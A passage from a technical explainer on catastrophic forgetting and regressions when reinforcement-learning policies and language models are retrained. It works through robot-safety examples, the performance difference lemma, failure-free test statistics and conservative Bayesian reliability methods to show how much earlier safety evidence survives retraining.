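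They repeated the training three times with different seeds for each combination of settings. A search procedure made the task harder until adaptation failed, then narrowed down the boundary between success and failure. They estimated the results for combinations the search had not tried from neighbouring ones. The table shows the share of combinations in which each algorithm was more likely than not to regress, counting only those to which it could adapt.

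| Task | PPO | Soft actor-critic | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 5% | 14% | 24% |
| Pendulum | 20% | 15% | 12% |
| MountainCar | 45% | 18% | 20% |
| Acrobot | 0% | 7% | 0% |

No algorithm was best throughout, and the percentages within a row are not directly comparable because each algorithm adapted to a different range of settings. In MountainCar, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, PPO adapted to the widest range but also regressed most often. Biagiola and Tonella suggest that the other two algorithms' replay buffers helped them retain the original task. The parking experiments by Nolle and colleagues support this explanation, since soft actor-critic kept its first skill as long as enough of the old data remained in its buffer.

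Longer retraining made regressions more common. Biagiola and Tonella doubled the maximum retraining time for one algorithm in each task. The range of settings to which the agents could adapt grew by 35% on average, while the share of that range without regressions fell by 10%. That share fell most for soft actor-critic in MountainCar, by about a fifth, while the range grew by 23%.

When the researchers varied three or four settings instead of two, regressions mostly became rarer. In MountainCar, PPO's share fell from 45% to 14%. The researchers think this is because the agents could then adapt only to versions closer to the original, so they had less to unlearn.

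Smaller changes to the environment sometimes caused regressions when larger ones did not. For DQN in CartPole, regressions occurred at pole lengths from 1.20 to 1.76 with low friction, but not in the surrounding settings. An engineer who found no regression after retraining with a somewhat longer pole therefore could not assume that an intermediate length was safe.

These figures come from agents that already had some protection against forgetting. Biagiola and Tonella restored the old replay buffers of DQN and soft actor-critic before retraining. For PPO, they set the limit on policy change to 0.08, because the agent could not recover its earlier performance at the usual values of 0.1 to 0.3. They checked that, with these settings, ten rounds of further training in the unchanged environment left the average reward where it had been.

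However, an average reward can hide changed actions and rare failures. In CartPole, an episode earns at most 500 points, and Biagiola and Tonella give 450 as an example of an acceptable average after retraining. An agent could drop the pole almost immediately in nearly one episode out of ten and still average 450.

More recent work measures safety separately from reward. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) used a simulated running robot that loses or regains a leg every million steps and has to keep its speed below about 3.2 metres per second. In another task, a robot arm has to move objects without tipping over a coffee mug. When an old condition comes back, they require the agent to match its earlier return and stay within its earlier safety limits. Existing methods generally failed to both stay within the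 limits and avoid forgetting. The limits apply on average, so even an agent that met them could sometimes run too fast.

### Language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Studies of these models usually measure whether answers to old tasks are still correct, since two differently worded answers can be equally good.

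*RL's Razor* tests supervised fine-tuning against GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and compares their rewards. The researchers used each method to train Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion parameters, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also used each method to train OpenVLA, a robot model with seven billion parameters, to pick up a can in simulation. The reward for GRPO recorded only success or failure, with no added penalty for moving away from the original model.

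They then tested the language models on six older benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, following instructions and programming, and tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers. Because the result depends on the training settings, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between the new and old tasks. As the models improved on the new task, their performance on the old ones stayed almost unchanged with reinforcement learning but fell considerably with supervised fine-tuning. In mathematics, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss on the old tasks.

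The researchers explain this by how far each method moves the model's probabilities. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C, and the original model chooses them with probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. Two retrained models both answer correctly 99% of the time:

- The first has probabilities of 0.7425, 0.2475 and 0.01. It has taken probability from C and shared it between A and B in their old proportions.
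- The second has learned from examples that all gave B, and has probabilities of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01.

The KL divergence from the original model is

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) ln[π₀(y) / π(y)]

where π₀ is the original model, π the retrained one, and the sum runs over the possible answers y. It comes to 0.43 for the first model and 2.74 for the second. The first still prefers A, whereas the second has switched to B without becoming any more accurate. Reinforcement learning tends towards the first kind of solution because it trains on answers that the model itself produces, and a model rarely produces answers it considers unlikely. Supervised examples can pull it towards any answer that their writer happened to choose.

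The researchers tested this explanation in a small experiment in which a network had to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. It could answer with any digit of the same parity, so there were many correct solutions. They measured forgetting on a second task, recognising items of clothing. The KL divergence on the digit task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, for both training methods. For the language models the figure was 71%, and the researchers attribute the rest to measurement noise.

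They also calculated which correct labels would move the network least, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. A supervised model trained on the outputs of a model that had learned by reinforcement forgot roughly as little as that model had. Both results suggest that forgetting depends on the set of answers a model learns to give, and that the algorithm matters mainly because it influences this set.

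A small KL divergence also limits W, the share of probability that moves between answers. By Pinsker's inequality, W is at most √(KL/2), so a divergence of 0.02 allows at most 10% of the probability to move. This guarantee covers only the prompts used to measure the divergence. *RL's Razor* measured it on prompts from the new task, and the link it reports to old tasks is a correlation.

Even when reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, it can still cause a lot, as it did on the more varied tasks that Luo and colleagues used. The models in *RL's Razor* were also small by current standards.

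Benchmark averages are a coarse measure of changed behaviour, because positive flips can cancel out negative ones. None of the six benchmarks tested whether the model still refused dangerous requests. A model can also get worse in ways that its developer's tests do not catch, as happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

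## When do a few changed actions make whole episodes unsafe?

A retrained robot may endanger someone on every run after changing its action in a single state, while another may change its actions in 30% of its logged states without harming anyone. The danger depends on how often the robot reaches each changed state, how much harm the new action does there, and whether the robot can recover afterwards. The share of changed states doesn't measure any of these.

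### From single steps to whole episodes

Suppose that at every step the retrained robot has a 0.001 chance of taking a harmful new action, regardless of what happened before. It gets through one step safely with probability 0.999, and through 1,000 steps with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one harmful new action in the episode is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

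If a robot acts acceptably in 99.9% of its steps, nearly two-thirds of its 1,000-step episodes would thus be unsafe, as would about 10% of its 100-step episodes. To keep unsafe episodes to 1% at 1,000 steps, the chance of an unacceptable action would have to be about 0.001% per step.

In practice the steps are not independent, because a greedy robot repeats its choice whenever it meets the same state. Harmful actions therefore cluster wherever the states that trigger them occur. An average of 0.001 harmful actions per step works out to an average of one per 1,000-step episode. Every episode could contain exactly one, which would make them all unsafe, or one episode in 1,000 could contain all 1,000. The share of unsafe episodes could therefore be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%.

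Coursey and colleagues set an average speed limit for their running robot. An agent could meet this limit by speeding briefly in every episode or by speeding throughout a few. They chose a soft limit deliberately, and note that with a hard limit it would be essential that the agent never forget safe behaviour.

The location of the changed states matters as much as their number. Suppose the retrained robot's action changes in only one state, so that it no longer brakes at the loading bay's only exit. It passes the exit in every episode, and the failure to brake leads to harm in 2% of them. Another robot has new actions in 500 states, all in a disused storeroom that it enters once in 10,000 episodes. Even if half of those visits lead to harm, only 0.005% of its episodes are harmful, which is one four-hundredth of the first robot's rate.

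This comparison assumes that the robot still stays out of the storeroom, and retraining may change that too.

### The performance difference lemma

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an exact formula for the effect of changed actions on return. It uses the advantage of an action,

A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s)

where V_π(s) is the value of state s under the old policy π. The advantage is the expected gain or loss from taking action a once in state s and following the old policy from then on. If J(π) is the expected return of a policy over a whole run, the performance difference lemma is

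J(π′) − J(π) = [1 / (1 − γ)] × E[A_π(s, a)], with s drawn from d_π′ and a from π′

Here π′ is the retrained policy, γ is the discount, and d_π′ is the distribution of states that the retrained policy visits, with later steps weighted less. The change in return is the average advantage of the retrained policy's actions multiplied by the effective length of the run, which is 100 steps when γ is 0.99.

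To see why this holds, suppose the retrained policy chooses the actions for the first k steps of an episode and the old policy chooses the rest. When k is zero, the expected return is the old policy's. Raising k by one replaces one old action with a new one, in whatever state the retrained policy has reached, and changes the expected return by the discounted advantage of that action. These changes add up to the whole difference between the two policies' expected returns. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) therefore describes the lemma as a form of credit assignment.

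If both policies are greedy, the advantage is zero wherever they choose the same action. Only the disagreement states, in which they choose different actions, contribute:

J(π′) − J(π) = Σ ρ_π′(s) × A_π(s, π′(s)), summed over disagreement states

where ρ_π′(s) is the expected number of times the retrained policy visits s, again with later visits counting less. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, write the lemma as a sum of this kind over all states. Each term multiplies how often the robot reaches a state by how much the new action costs there. The cost includes the chance of recovery, because the advantage takes into account everything that follows the action if the old policy takes over again.

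The formula also applies to harm. If a collision that ends the episode scores 1, everything else scores 0, and scores are not discounted, J is the probability of a collision in an episode. The sum is then the change in that probability due to retraining.

The visits in the formula are those of the retrained policy, but the engineer's logs contain the states that the old policy visited. Kakade and Langford call this kind of discrepancy a measure mismatch. Weighting the advantages by old visits gives an approximation, which Schulman and colleagues use for training. They show that it is accurate for very small changes to the policy, and that the true return falls short of it by at most

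4εγα² / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the size of the largest advantage and α is the largest value of W, the probability moved between actions, in any state. With a discount of 0.99 and α at 0.01, the shortfall is at most about 4ε. For a greedy policy, however, a single switched action anywhere makes α equal to 1. The limit is then about 39,600ε, which is too loose to rule anything out.

Training can greatly change how often an agent visits each state. In a two-state example from Kakade and Langford, the agent at first spends 20% of its time in the second state. Training makes it more likely to stay in the first, and at one point it spends only a ten-millionth of its time in the second. The policy was a lookup table, so spillover did not cause this change. In a two-state example from Wołczyk and colleagues, the policy for both states depends on the same adjustable number. A small disturbance to that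 number makes the agent visit the first state more often, and training there moves the number further, until the agent loses the ability to reach the second state and stay there.

The lemma compares two policies in the same environment. If the warehouse floor has changed too, the engineer also needs to know how the old policy would perform on the new floor. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* gives a companion result that compares one policy in two environments.

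### Acceptable actions that add up to a collision

Suppose the robot makes a decision every half second. "Go" keeps its speed constant, and "brake" reduces it by 1 metre per second every second. The robot must stop at least 1 metre from a person. The old robot approaches at 2 metres per second, starts braking 4 metres away and stops at 2 metres, so its log contains four states in which it is moving.

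The retrained robot chooses "go" in all four logged states. To check these new actions, an engineer sets up each state in a simulator, applies "go" once, and then switches back to the old policy, which brakes.

| Logged distance | Logged speed | Final distance after one "go", then braking |
|---|---|---|
| 4.00 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.00 m |
| 3.13 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.25 m |
| 2.50 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.50 m |
| 2.13 m | 0.5 m/s | 1.75 m |

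Every new action passes, but when the retrained robot drives by itself, its first "go" takes it to 3 metres from the person at 2 metres per second. The old robot had always slowed down by that point, so its log contains no such state. If the retrained robot chooses "go" again, it will be 2 metres away and need exactly 2 metres to stop, so braking then would stop it just as it touches the person. If it chooses "go" a third time, it will hit the person while still moving, even if it then brakes.

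In the lemma's terms, "go" at 3 metres and full speed has a large negative advantage. The retrained robot visits this state on every approach, but an average over the old log gives it no weight. The same check would have caught the fault if the log had included one run in which somebody stepped out 3 metres in front of the robot while it was moving at full speed. A rule that checks only the next step could still miss the fault, because the robot has not touched anyone after the second "go". The engineer would have to label as unsafe any state in which the robot is too close to stop in time.

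### Whether the agent can recover

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analyse the same problem for a program that learns to copy an expert. Their results carry over if the old policy is treated as the expert and the retrained one as the copy. If the two disagree with probability ε in the states the old policy visits, and an episode has T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, retraining can increase the episode's total loss by up to T²ε. Roughly, the chance of leaving the old policy's path is up to Tε, and every remaining step may then go wrong.

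Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. Its error rate is ε when the previous item is correct, but in use it has to rely on its own last prediction. With ε at 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the formula for this example gives about 284 expected mistakes, compared with one if the program received the correct previous item at every step.

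The extra cost is much smaller if the old policy can recover from a wrong action. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the old policy takes over afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uTε, which is 5 for u = 5 and the same numbers as before. If the old policy gets back to its usual states within a few steps, u stays small however long the episode is.

However, this smaller bound depends on how often the two policies disagree in the states that the retrained policy visits, which the old logs don't show. If a retrained robot can no longer recover from mistakes, it may rarely disagree with the old policy in logged states but disagree almost constantly after its first mistake.

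*SafeExplorer* (2026) reports tests in which a separate recovery policy started from states that a trained policy had driven simulated robots into. It recovered 97% to 100% of the time for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and Go1, a four-legged robot, but only 70% to 91% of the time for Ant, another four-legged robot. These figures come from one representative run per environment. If an episode contained ten independent mistakes, a robot with a 97% chance of recovering from each would survive all ten in 74% of episodes, while a robot with a 70% chance would do so in only 3%.

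### Two grid worlds

Anisimov and colleagues measured the share of safe states and the share of safe episodes after retraining. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a 4 by 4 grid and earns 1 point for reaching the goal. Falling into a hole ends the episode. In Poisoned Apple, the agent moves around a 5 by 5 grid, gaining a point for each safe apple and losing one for each poisoned apple. Stepping onto a poisoned apple counts as unsafe, but the episode continues until the agent has collected all the safe apples.

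The researchers first trained a policy that was safe in every safety-critical state (a state with at least one unsafe action). They then moved the holes or the apples, continued training with PPO without any constraint to preserve the old behaviour, and tested the retrained policy on the original layout. They repeated this with ten random seeds per environment.

| Result on the original task | Frozen Lake | Poisoned Apple |
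|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical states with a safe action | 88% | 93% |
| Safe episodes | 10% | 100% |
| Average reward before retraining | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| Average reward after retraining | 0.00 | 0.91 |

In Frozen Lake, an unsafe move in one square can make every episode unsafe if the agent's route crosses that square. The standard 4 by 4 map has eight squares next to a hole. If the original task used that map, 88% means that the agent chose an unsafe move in only one of the eight. A greedy agent that starts from the same square and whose moves always succeed follows the same route every time, so it would walk into the same hole in every episode. The reported spread between seeds is consistent with this explanation, because nine unsafe policies and one safe one would produce it. The safe policy still earned no reward, so it avoided the holes without reaching the goal.

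In Poisoned Apple, the retrained policy also had unsafe actions, but no test episode reached the states where it would have taken them. A state in this game includes the positions of the agent and the remaining apples, so a single route passes through only a small fraction of the possible states. A different starting square or another round of training could still lead the agent to the states where it acts unsafely.

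A test on the new layout would not have revealed either fault, since the retrained policies completed the task there with every seed. In Frozen Lake, the agent lost its safe route through the old layout even though its input identified which of the two layouts it was in. Its retraining took at most 50,000 steps, compared with up to 500,000 for its original training.

Anisimov and colleagues also tried other Frozen Lake layouts of 4 by 4, 6 by 6 and 8 by 8 squares. After unconstrained retraining, the policy was safe in 53%, 52% and 49% of safety-critical states respectively, but in no episodes. When they added a penalty for changing important weights, the policy was safe in 67% of these states on the smallest layout and 79% on the largest, while the share of safe episodes fell from 30% to 12%.

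These are all small grid worlds in which the researchers could list every safety-critical state, so the percentages don't indicate how often a warehouse robot would fail. But they show that neither measure can substitute for the other. The paper's definition of episode safety blurs the two, because its formula averages over visited states while the accompanying text describes a share of episodes. An episode with one unsafe action in ten steps would score 90% by the formula and zero by the description. The Frozen Lake results fit the description. The paper's main proposed method, which restricts the weights to a certified region, kept every episode safe on the original tasks.

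### A higher average with a new failure

Suppose the old warehouse robot earns a return of 100 on every run and never hits anyone. The retrained robot drives faster and earns 102 on most runs, but on one run in 1,000 it hits someone and earns −500. Its average return is

0.999 × 102 + 0.001 × (−500) ≈ 101.4

The average has risen by 1.4 although the robot now injures people. At 200 runs a day, it would hit someone about once every five days. In the lemma's sum, many small gains from faster driving outweigh one large but rare loss. Kakade and Langford make the related point that, during training, expected return barely changes when the policy improves in unlikely states, even when the agent needs those improvements to perform well.

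A larger penalty would bring the retrained robot's average under 100 only if the collision run scored below about −1,900. Even then, the average would reveal the problem only if the test runs included a collision. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that achieves high data throughput by flying too close to obstacles. It argues that safety is more than another term in the reward, partly because a violation can be rare but catastrophic.

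An engineer can record collisions separately from return, so that faster deliveries cannot offset them. The collision rate would then rise from zero to 1 in 1,000 runs. But the retrained robot has a 61% chance of hitting nobody in a test of 500 runs. In that case, the engineer would see an average return of 102, which is higher than the old robot's, and still no collisions.

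## How much of the earlier safety evidence still holds after retraining?

Before the warehouse robot's first release, its owner collected evidence that it was safe: 3,000 test runs without a collision, a mathematical proof about the network, an analysis of the hazards in the aisles, and a proof that an automatic brake works. A year of operating records was added later. Retraining changes only the network's weights, so the evidence about the aisles and the brake may still hold. The test runs, the proof about the network and the operating records all concern the old policy, which is no longer in use.

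| Evidence | What it is about | What to recheck after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | The old weights | Repeat the runs, or find those in which both policies would have acted identically |
| Operating record | The old weights, in the conditions of that time | Make the same comparison, and check whether conditions have changed |
| Formal proof about the network | The old weights | Recalculate the proof's bounds for the new weights |
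| Hazard analysis | The task | Look for hazards that the old policy never created |
| Environment model, such as a simulator | The floor, the brakes and the people | Check its accuracy in the states that the new policy reaches |
| Proof about a runtime guard | The guard, the sensors and the brakes | Look for assumptions about the policy, and check that they still hold |

A hazard analysis lists the ways a task can lead to harm. Someone stepping out from behind shelving is a hazard whichever policy drives the robot. But if the old policy never drove the robot close behind people, the analysts may not have considered what happens when someone steps back. Similarly, engineers may have checked the simulator's braking distances only up to 1.5 metres per second, because the old policy rarely drove faster. If the retrained policy drives at 2 metres per second, its simulated results depend on braking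 distances that nobody has checked.

### Runtime guards and operating records

A runtime guard is a separate component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions while the policy is running. Suppose the robot's guard overrides "go" whenever one more "go", followed by full braking, would bring the robot within 1 metre of a person who is standing still. With a decision every half second and braking of 1 metre per second every second, the guard allows "go" at speed v and distance d only if

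d − 0.5v − v²/2 ≥ 1

At 2 metres per second, the person must be at least 4 metres away. The proof that this rule works uses only the speed, the distance and the brakes. It would hold even for a policy that chose "go" every time, so it remains valid after retraining.

Now suppose shelving at a corner hides people until the robot is 2 metres away. At 1 metre per second, the robot can still stop 1 metre from the person. At 2 metres per second, it may need 3 metres to stop, which would be too late to avoid hitting them. If the designers judged the corner safe because the old policy always slowed down there, that judgement may not hold after retraining. The new policy may not slow down, making the corner dangerous even though the guard works as designed.

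*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) discusses adding a safety monitor to an otherwise unchanged system. Unless the monitor itself causes a failure, which is unlikely, the system can fail only where it would have failed without the monitor, so its failure rate cannot rise. This argument no longer works if the team also retrains the policy, because the new policy may fail in cases that the old one handled and the monitor misses.

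According to Salako and colleagues, the international safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. A policy's earlier record therefore wouldn't count as evidence after retraining. They think this may be too strict, because a small change rarely reduces reliability radically. In their view the old record is still relevant, though it is hard to say how relevant. There is less reason for optimism about retrained networks, given how often Biagiola and Tonella's agents regressed.

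### What 3,000 runs without a failure show

If a robot fails in a fraction p of episodes, and the episodes are independent, the probability that it completes n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this is just under 5%. A robot that failed at least once per 1,000 episodes on average would have been unlikely to pass the test, so the result supports a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

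Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives the general rule. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate p after n tests without a failure is about 3/n. For 99% confidence it is about 4.6/n. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, which would take about 46,000 failure-free tests to support with 99% confidence. A single failure during the test raises the 95% limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the robot's owner would need about 4,700 episodes instead of 3,000 to support the same claim.

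The 95% describes how reliable the test is, not the probability that this robot fails less than once in 1,000 episodes. That probability also depends on how plausible a low failure rate was before the test.

Independence is a strong assumption. If one worker spends an afternoon at the packing station, hundreds of episodes may involve the same person walking the same way. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which a failure is followed by another failure with probability λ. The chance of n successes in a row is then

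(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p / (1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹

For independent episodes, λ equals p and the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. If λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average. A robot that fails in 1 of 1,000 episodes then has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 episodes, and the owner would need about 30,000 episodes to reduce that chance to the usual 5%. If λ is 1, the robot either always fails or never fails, so its chance of passing is 99.9% however long the test lasts.

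Salako and Zhao calculated that if an assessor gives even a 5% probability to positive correlation of this kind, then on the most cautious reading, confidence in the system rises at first as successes accumulate, but later falls towards zero. A very long run of successes can also mean that the tests are too easy, or that the test oracle, the rule that decides whether an outcome is acceptable, is missing failures. A follow-up paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2024), reports that in some scenarios a record without failures supports less confidence than one with a few.

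### Sharing an episode until the first disagreement

The 3/n rule applies to the policy that drove the 3,000 episodes. The retrained policy has driven none, but the old logs may still contain evidence about it. The argument and example that follow are an original calculation, not a published result.

An engineer can compare the old and retrained policies by feeding a logged episode to the retrained network step by step. This comparison assumes that both policies are deterministic, so each always takes the same action for the same input, and that the environment has not changed. Both policies start in the same state. If they choose the same action, the robot moves the same way, the people around it react the same way, and both policies reach the same second state. If they agree at every step, the retrained policy would have produced the same episode with the same outcome. This holds even if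 people move at random, because the engineer is comparing the policies under the same chance events that the log recorded.

If the two policies choose different actions at some step, the episode is the same for both only up to that step. In the earlier braking example, the old robot began to brake 4 metres from a person, but the retrained one chose "go" in the same state. The rest of that log is not evidence about the retrained robot, because it would already have left the recorded path.

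Suppose the engineer checks 3,000 failure-free logged episodes this way, and the two policies agree throughout 2,940 of them. For each of the other 60, the engineer loads the state at the first disagreement into a simulator and runs the retrained policy from there to the end of the episode. If none of the 60 fails, the retrained policy has 3,000 failure-free episodes, and the 3/n rule again supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If one fails, the engineer has found a regression, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 1.6 in 1,000.

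Schulman and colleagues note that a system can usually be restored to a stored state only in simulation. If the engineer has no suitable simulator, 60 episodes, or 2%, have no known outcome for the retrained policy. The cautious approach is to count all 60 as failures, because dropping them and claiming 2,940 failure-free episodes would leave out the episodes in which the robot's behaviour changed. The 95% limit on the failure rate is then about 2.5%, or 1 in 40, which is 25 times the old limit. If the engineer could resume 45 of the 60 and none failed, only the other 15 would count as failures, and the limit would be about 0.8%.

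Schulman and colleagues use a related idea, coupling, to prove their limit on how much return a changed policy can lose. Two policies that choose at random can draw their actions from shared random numbers, so that they choose the same action as often as possible. In a state where a share W of the probability has moved between actions, they then choose the same action with probability 1 − W. If W is at most α in every state, they choose the same actions for t steps in a row with probability at least (1 − α)ᵗ.

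Like the limit on return, this formula gives no guarantee once a greedy policy has switched even one action. The engineer can avoid this problem by replaying the logs and counting the episodes in which the old and new policies choose different actions. A switch in the disused storeroom then adds to the count only the few episodes that go there.

Coupling also extends the replay to policies that act at random. If the old policy took action a in state s, the coupled retrained policy takes it too with probability

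min(1, π′(a|s) / π(a|s))

Suppose the old robot braked with probability 0.99 near people and the retrained one brakes with probability 0.97. If their random choices are matched to agree as often as possible, the two robots take the same action with probability 0.98 at each such step, but the probability that they agree on all of 50 such steps is only 0.36. In long episodes, small changes in action probabilities can therefore make most of the old evidence inapplicable to the retrained robot.

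### When the replay argument fails

Teams often retrain a policy because its environment has changed, and the same actions may then lead to different outcomes. If a warehouse gets a smoother floor, for example, the old and new policies may brake at the same point, but the robot now stops later than it did in the old logs. Those logs still count as evidence for areas with the old floor, provided nothing else there has changed.

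The logs must also include every input the network received at every decision, so that the engineer can find the first disagreement. If the robot stored only every tenth reading, the policies may have disagreed at one of the nine in between. Recurrent policies cause less trouble here than in a comparison of single states, because as long as the two policies agree, the recorded history is the one the retrained network would have had. Resuming an episode takes more information than finding the disagreement, because the simulator also needs what the robot could not see, such as a person behind the shelf.

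The logged episodes must also resemble those the robot will meet. If they all come from the day shift, the limit of 1 in 1,000 applies only to the day shift, even if the retrained policy matches every logged action. If the robot will spend half its time on a new route, the safety evidence must include data from that route.

The team also can't use the same logs for training and for comparing the new policy with the old one. A network trained to imitate the old policy on these 3,000 episodes may agree with it on those episodes but not on others. Choosing between candidates by their test results causes a similar problem. Suppose a team trains 20 versions that each fail once in 1,000 episodes on average, tests each on its own 3,000 episodes, and releases one that has no failures. Each version has only a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The team can avoid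 both problems by setting aside logs that it uses only once, after choosing the final weights.

Exact agreement is rare when actions are continuous. If the old policy sets a speed of 0.50 metres per second and the retrained one 0.51, they disagree at the first step, and probably in all 3,000 episodes. Ignoring differences this small is risky, because over a minute they can put the robot 0.6 metres away from its old path. It then receives different inputs, which can lead to larger differences in speed. An engineer could tolerate small differences only with a separate argument that the two paths stay within a certain distance of each other, and that the old path never came that close to a collision. Otherwise, the engineer has to rerun every episode with the new policy.

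### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

An assessor who cannot replay the logs but thinks the old record should still count can include it using Bayesian statistics. They start with a prior distribution, which describes how likely they consider each possible failure rate before the new tests, and update it with the test results. Few assessors can justify a complete prior distribution, so in conservative Bayesian inference they state only a few beliefs that they can defend. They then calculate the result for every prior that fits those beliefs and use the worst one.

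Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, apply this method to a system whose replacement does the same job in the same environment. In their simplest useful case, the assessor needs two beliefs:

- The old system's failure rate is at most p, with probability b.
- The new system's failure rate is no higher than the old one's, with probability c.

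Both are true with a probability of at least b + c − 1. In that case, the new system's failure rate is at most p. In all other cases, the worst possibility is that it fails every time. Before any new test, the expected failure rate can therefore be as high as

1 − (b + c − 1)(1 − p)

With p at 0.001, b at 0.99 and c at 0.9, this allows an expected failure rate of 0.111, even though the old system has a good record and confidence in the replacement is fairly strong. But a system that fails that often would soon fail a test, so the figure drops to 0.005 after ten failure-free tests and 0.00104 after 1,000.

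For the warehouse robot, the 3,000 old episodes give p = 0.001, and b = 0.95 if the assessor treats 95% confidence as a 95% belief. The table shows the worst-case expected failure rate from Littlewood and colleagues' formula for two values of c. The last column is for an assessor who ignores the old record and initially treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which is a common choice but not a worst case.

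| New failure-free episodes | c = 0.9 | c = 0.5 | Old record ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.0016 | 0.0042 | 0.0098 |
| 1,000 | 0.0011 | 0.0013 | 0.0010 |
| 3,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.0003 |

The old record helps most in the first few hundred episodes. After that, the result barely improves, because it can never fall below p. The assessor has said only that the old failure rate is at most 0.001 and that the new one is no higher, so in the worst case both are exactly 0.001. Littlewood and colleagues show that the result can fall below p if the assessor also gives some probability to the old system being perfect. With that probability at 0.5, b at 0.99 and c at 0.9, the result after 10,000 failure-free tests is 0.000037 instead of 0.001. But a 0.5 probability that a neural-network policy is perfect would be hard to defend.

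The value of c needs evidence too. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that 0.5 is a cautious choice after a bug fix, since programmers are more likely to improve a program than to make it worse. There is no similar record of retraining usually improving a policy. After Anisimov and colleagues retrained without constraints in Frozen Lake, most episodes on the original layout were unsafe. Even 0.5 would be too high for a policy retrained that way and then returned to its original task.

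Replaying the logs can supply some of the missing evidence. Without it, the assessor has to allow for the possibility that the retrained robot fails every time. If the two policies agree in all but 60 of 3,000 episodes, the retrained robot can fail in at most about 2.5% of episodes. If the assessor treats that limit as certain and c is 0.9, the worst-case expected failure rate before any new test falls from 0.15 to about 0.005.

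Littlewood and colleagues prove that using the old system's distribution of failure rates as the prior for the new one is too optimistic, even when the new system is certain to be no worse. In one of their examples, the assessor has this certainty and sees 100,000 failure-free tests. The worst-case expected failure rate is then 0.000026, about three times what the assessor would get by using the old distribution as the prior. The tests rule out high failure rates, but the new system may be only just good enough to pass them.

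Salako and colleagues later extended the method to claims that a failure rate is below a given limit. One of their examples is a self-driving car that moves to a second city, which is mathematically the same problem as a change of software. The company wants to be 95% confident that the car causes fewer than one fatal event per 100 million miles, and it starts out 90% confident that the car meets a target 100 times stricter. If it ignored the evidence from the first city, the car would have to drive about 75 million miles in the second without a fatal event.

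When the record from the first city is short, the method can require more new miles than if the company had ignored that city. As the record grows, the number of new miles needed falls and can reach zero, but with a still longer record it rises again without limit. This happens because the stated beliefs allow for a car that is excellent in the first city and slightly too dangerous in the second, and a very long record in the first city makes this combination look more likely. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to such a belief, and advise assessors who get results like this to check whether they have left out something they know.

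The worst-case prior also depends on the claim. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution for the probability that software will handle a given number of future demands without failing. The worst-case prior for that probability differs from the one for a limit on the failure rate. An assessor who has calculated a cautious limit for the robot therefore cannot reuse the same prior to predict whether it will complete its next 200 runs without failing, and has to redo the calculation from the stated beliefs.

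### When a formal proof can be reused

A formal proof about a network covers every input in a given range, including untested ones. For example, it might show that "brake" scores higher than "go" for all distances below 3 metres and all speeds up to 2 metres per second. Retraining changes the scores, but the result may still hold if the proof showed a margin between them.

In the earlier linear example, one update at the coat raised the two weights for "go" by 0.08 and 0.06. Suppose a proof had shown that "brake" leads by at least 0.10 wherever the first feature is between 0.9 and 1 and the second is between 0 and 0.1. In that range, the update raises the score for "go" by at most

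0.08 × 1 + 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.086

"Brake" therefore still leads by at least 0.014, so the engineer does not need a new proof. A second update of the same size would use up the margin.

In a deep network, the effect of a weight change is harder to bound. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) describes a way to allow for changes in advance. The verifier, a program that searches for such proofs, replaces each weight with an interval and calculates a range that contains every output the network could produce with weights in those intervals. If the whole range is acceptable, the proof holds for all of these networks. After retraining, the engineer only needs to check that every new weight is inside its interval. Wider intervals leave more room for retraining but also widen the calculated range, which may then include unacceptable outputs that none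 of these networks could produce. If retraining changed only the last layer, the results for the earlier layers remain valid, and the paper gives a shorter calculation for that case.

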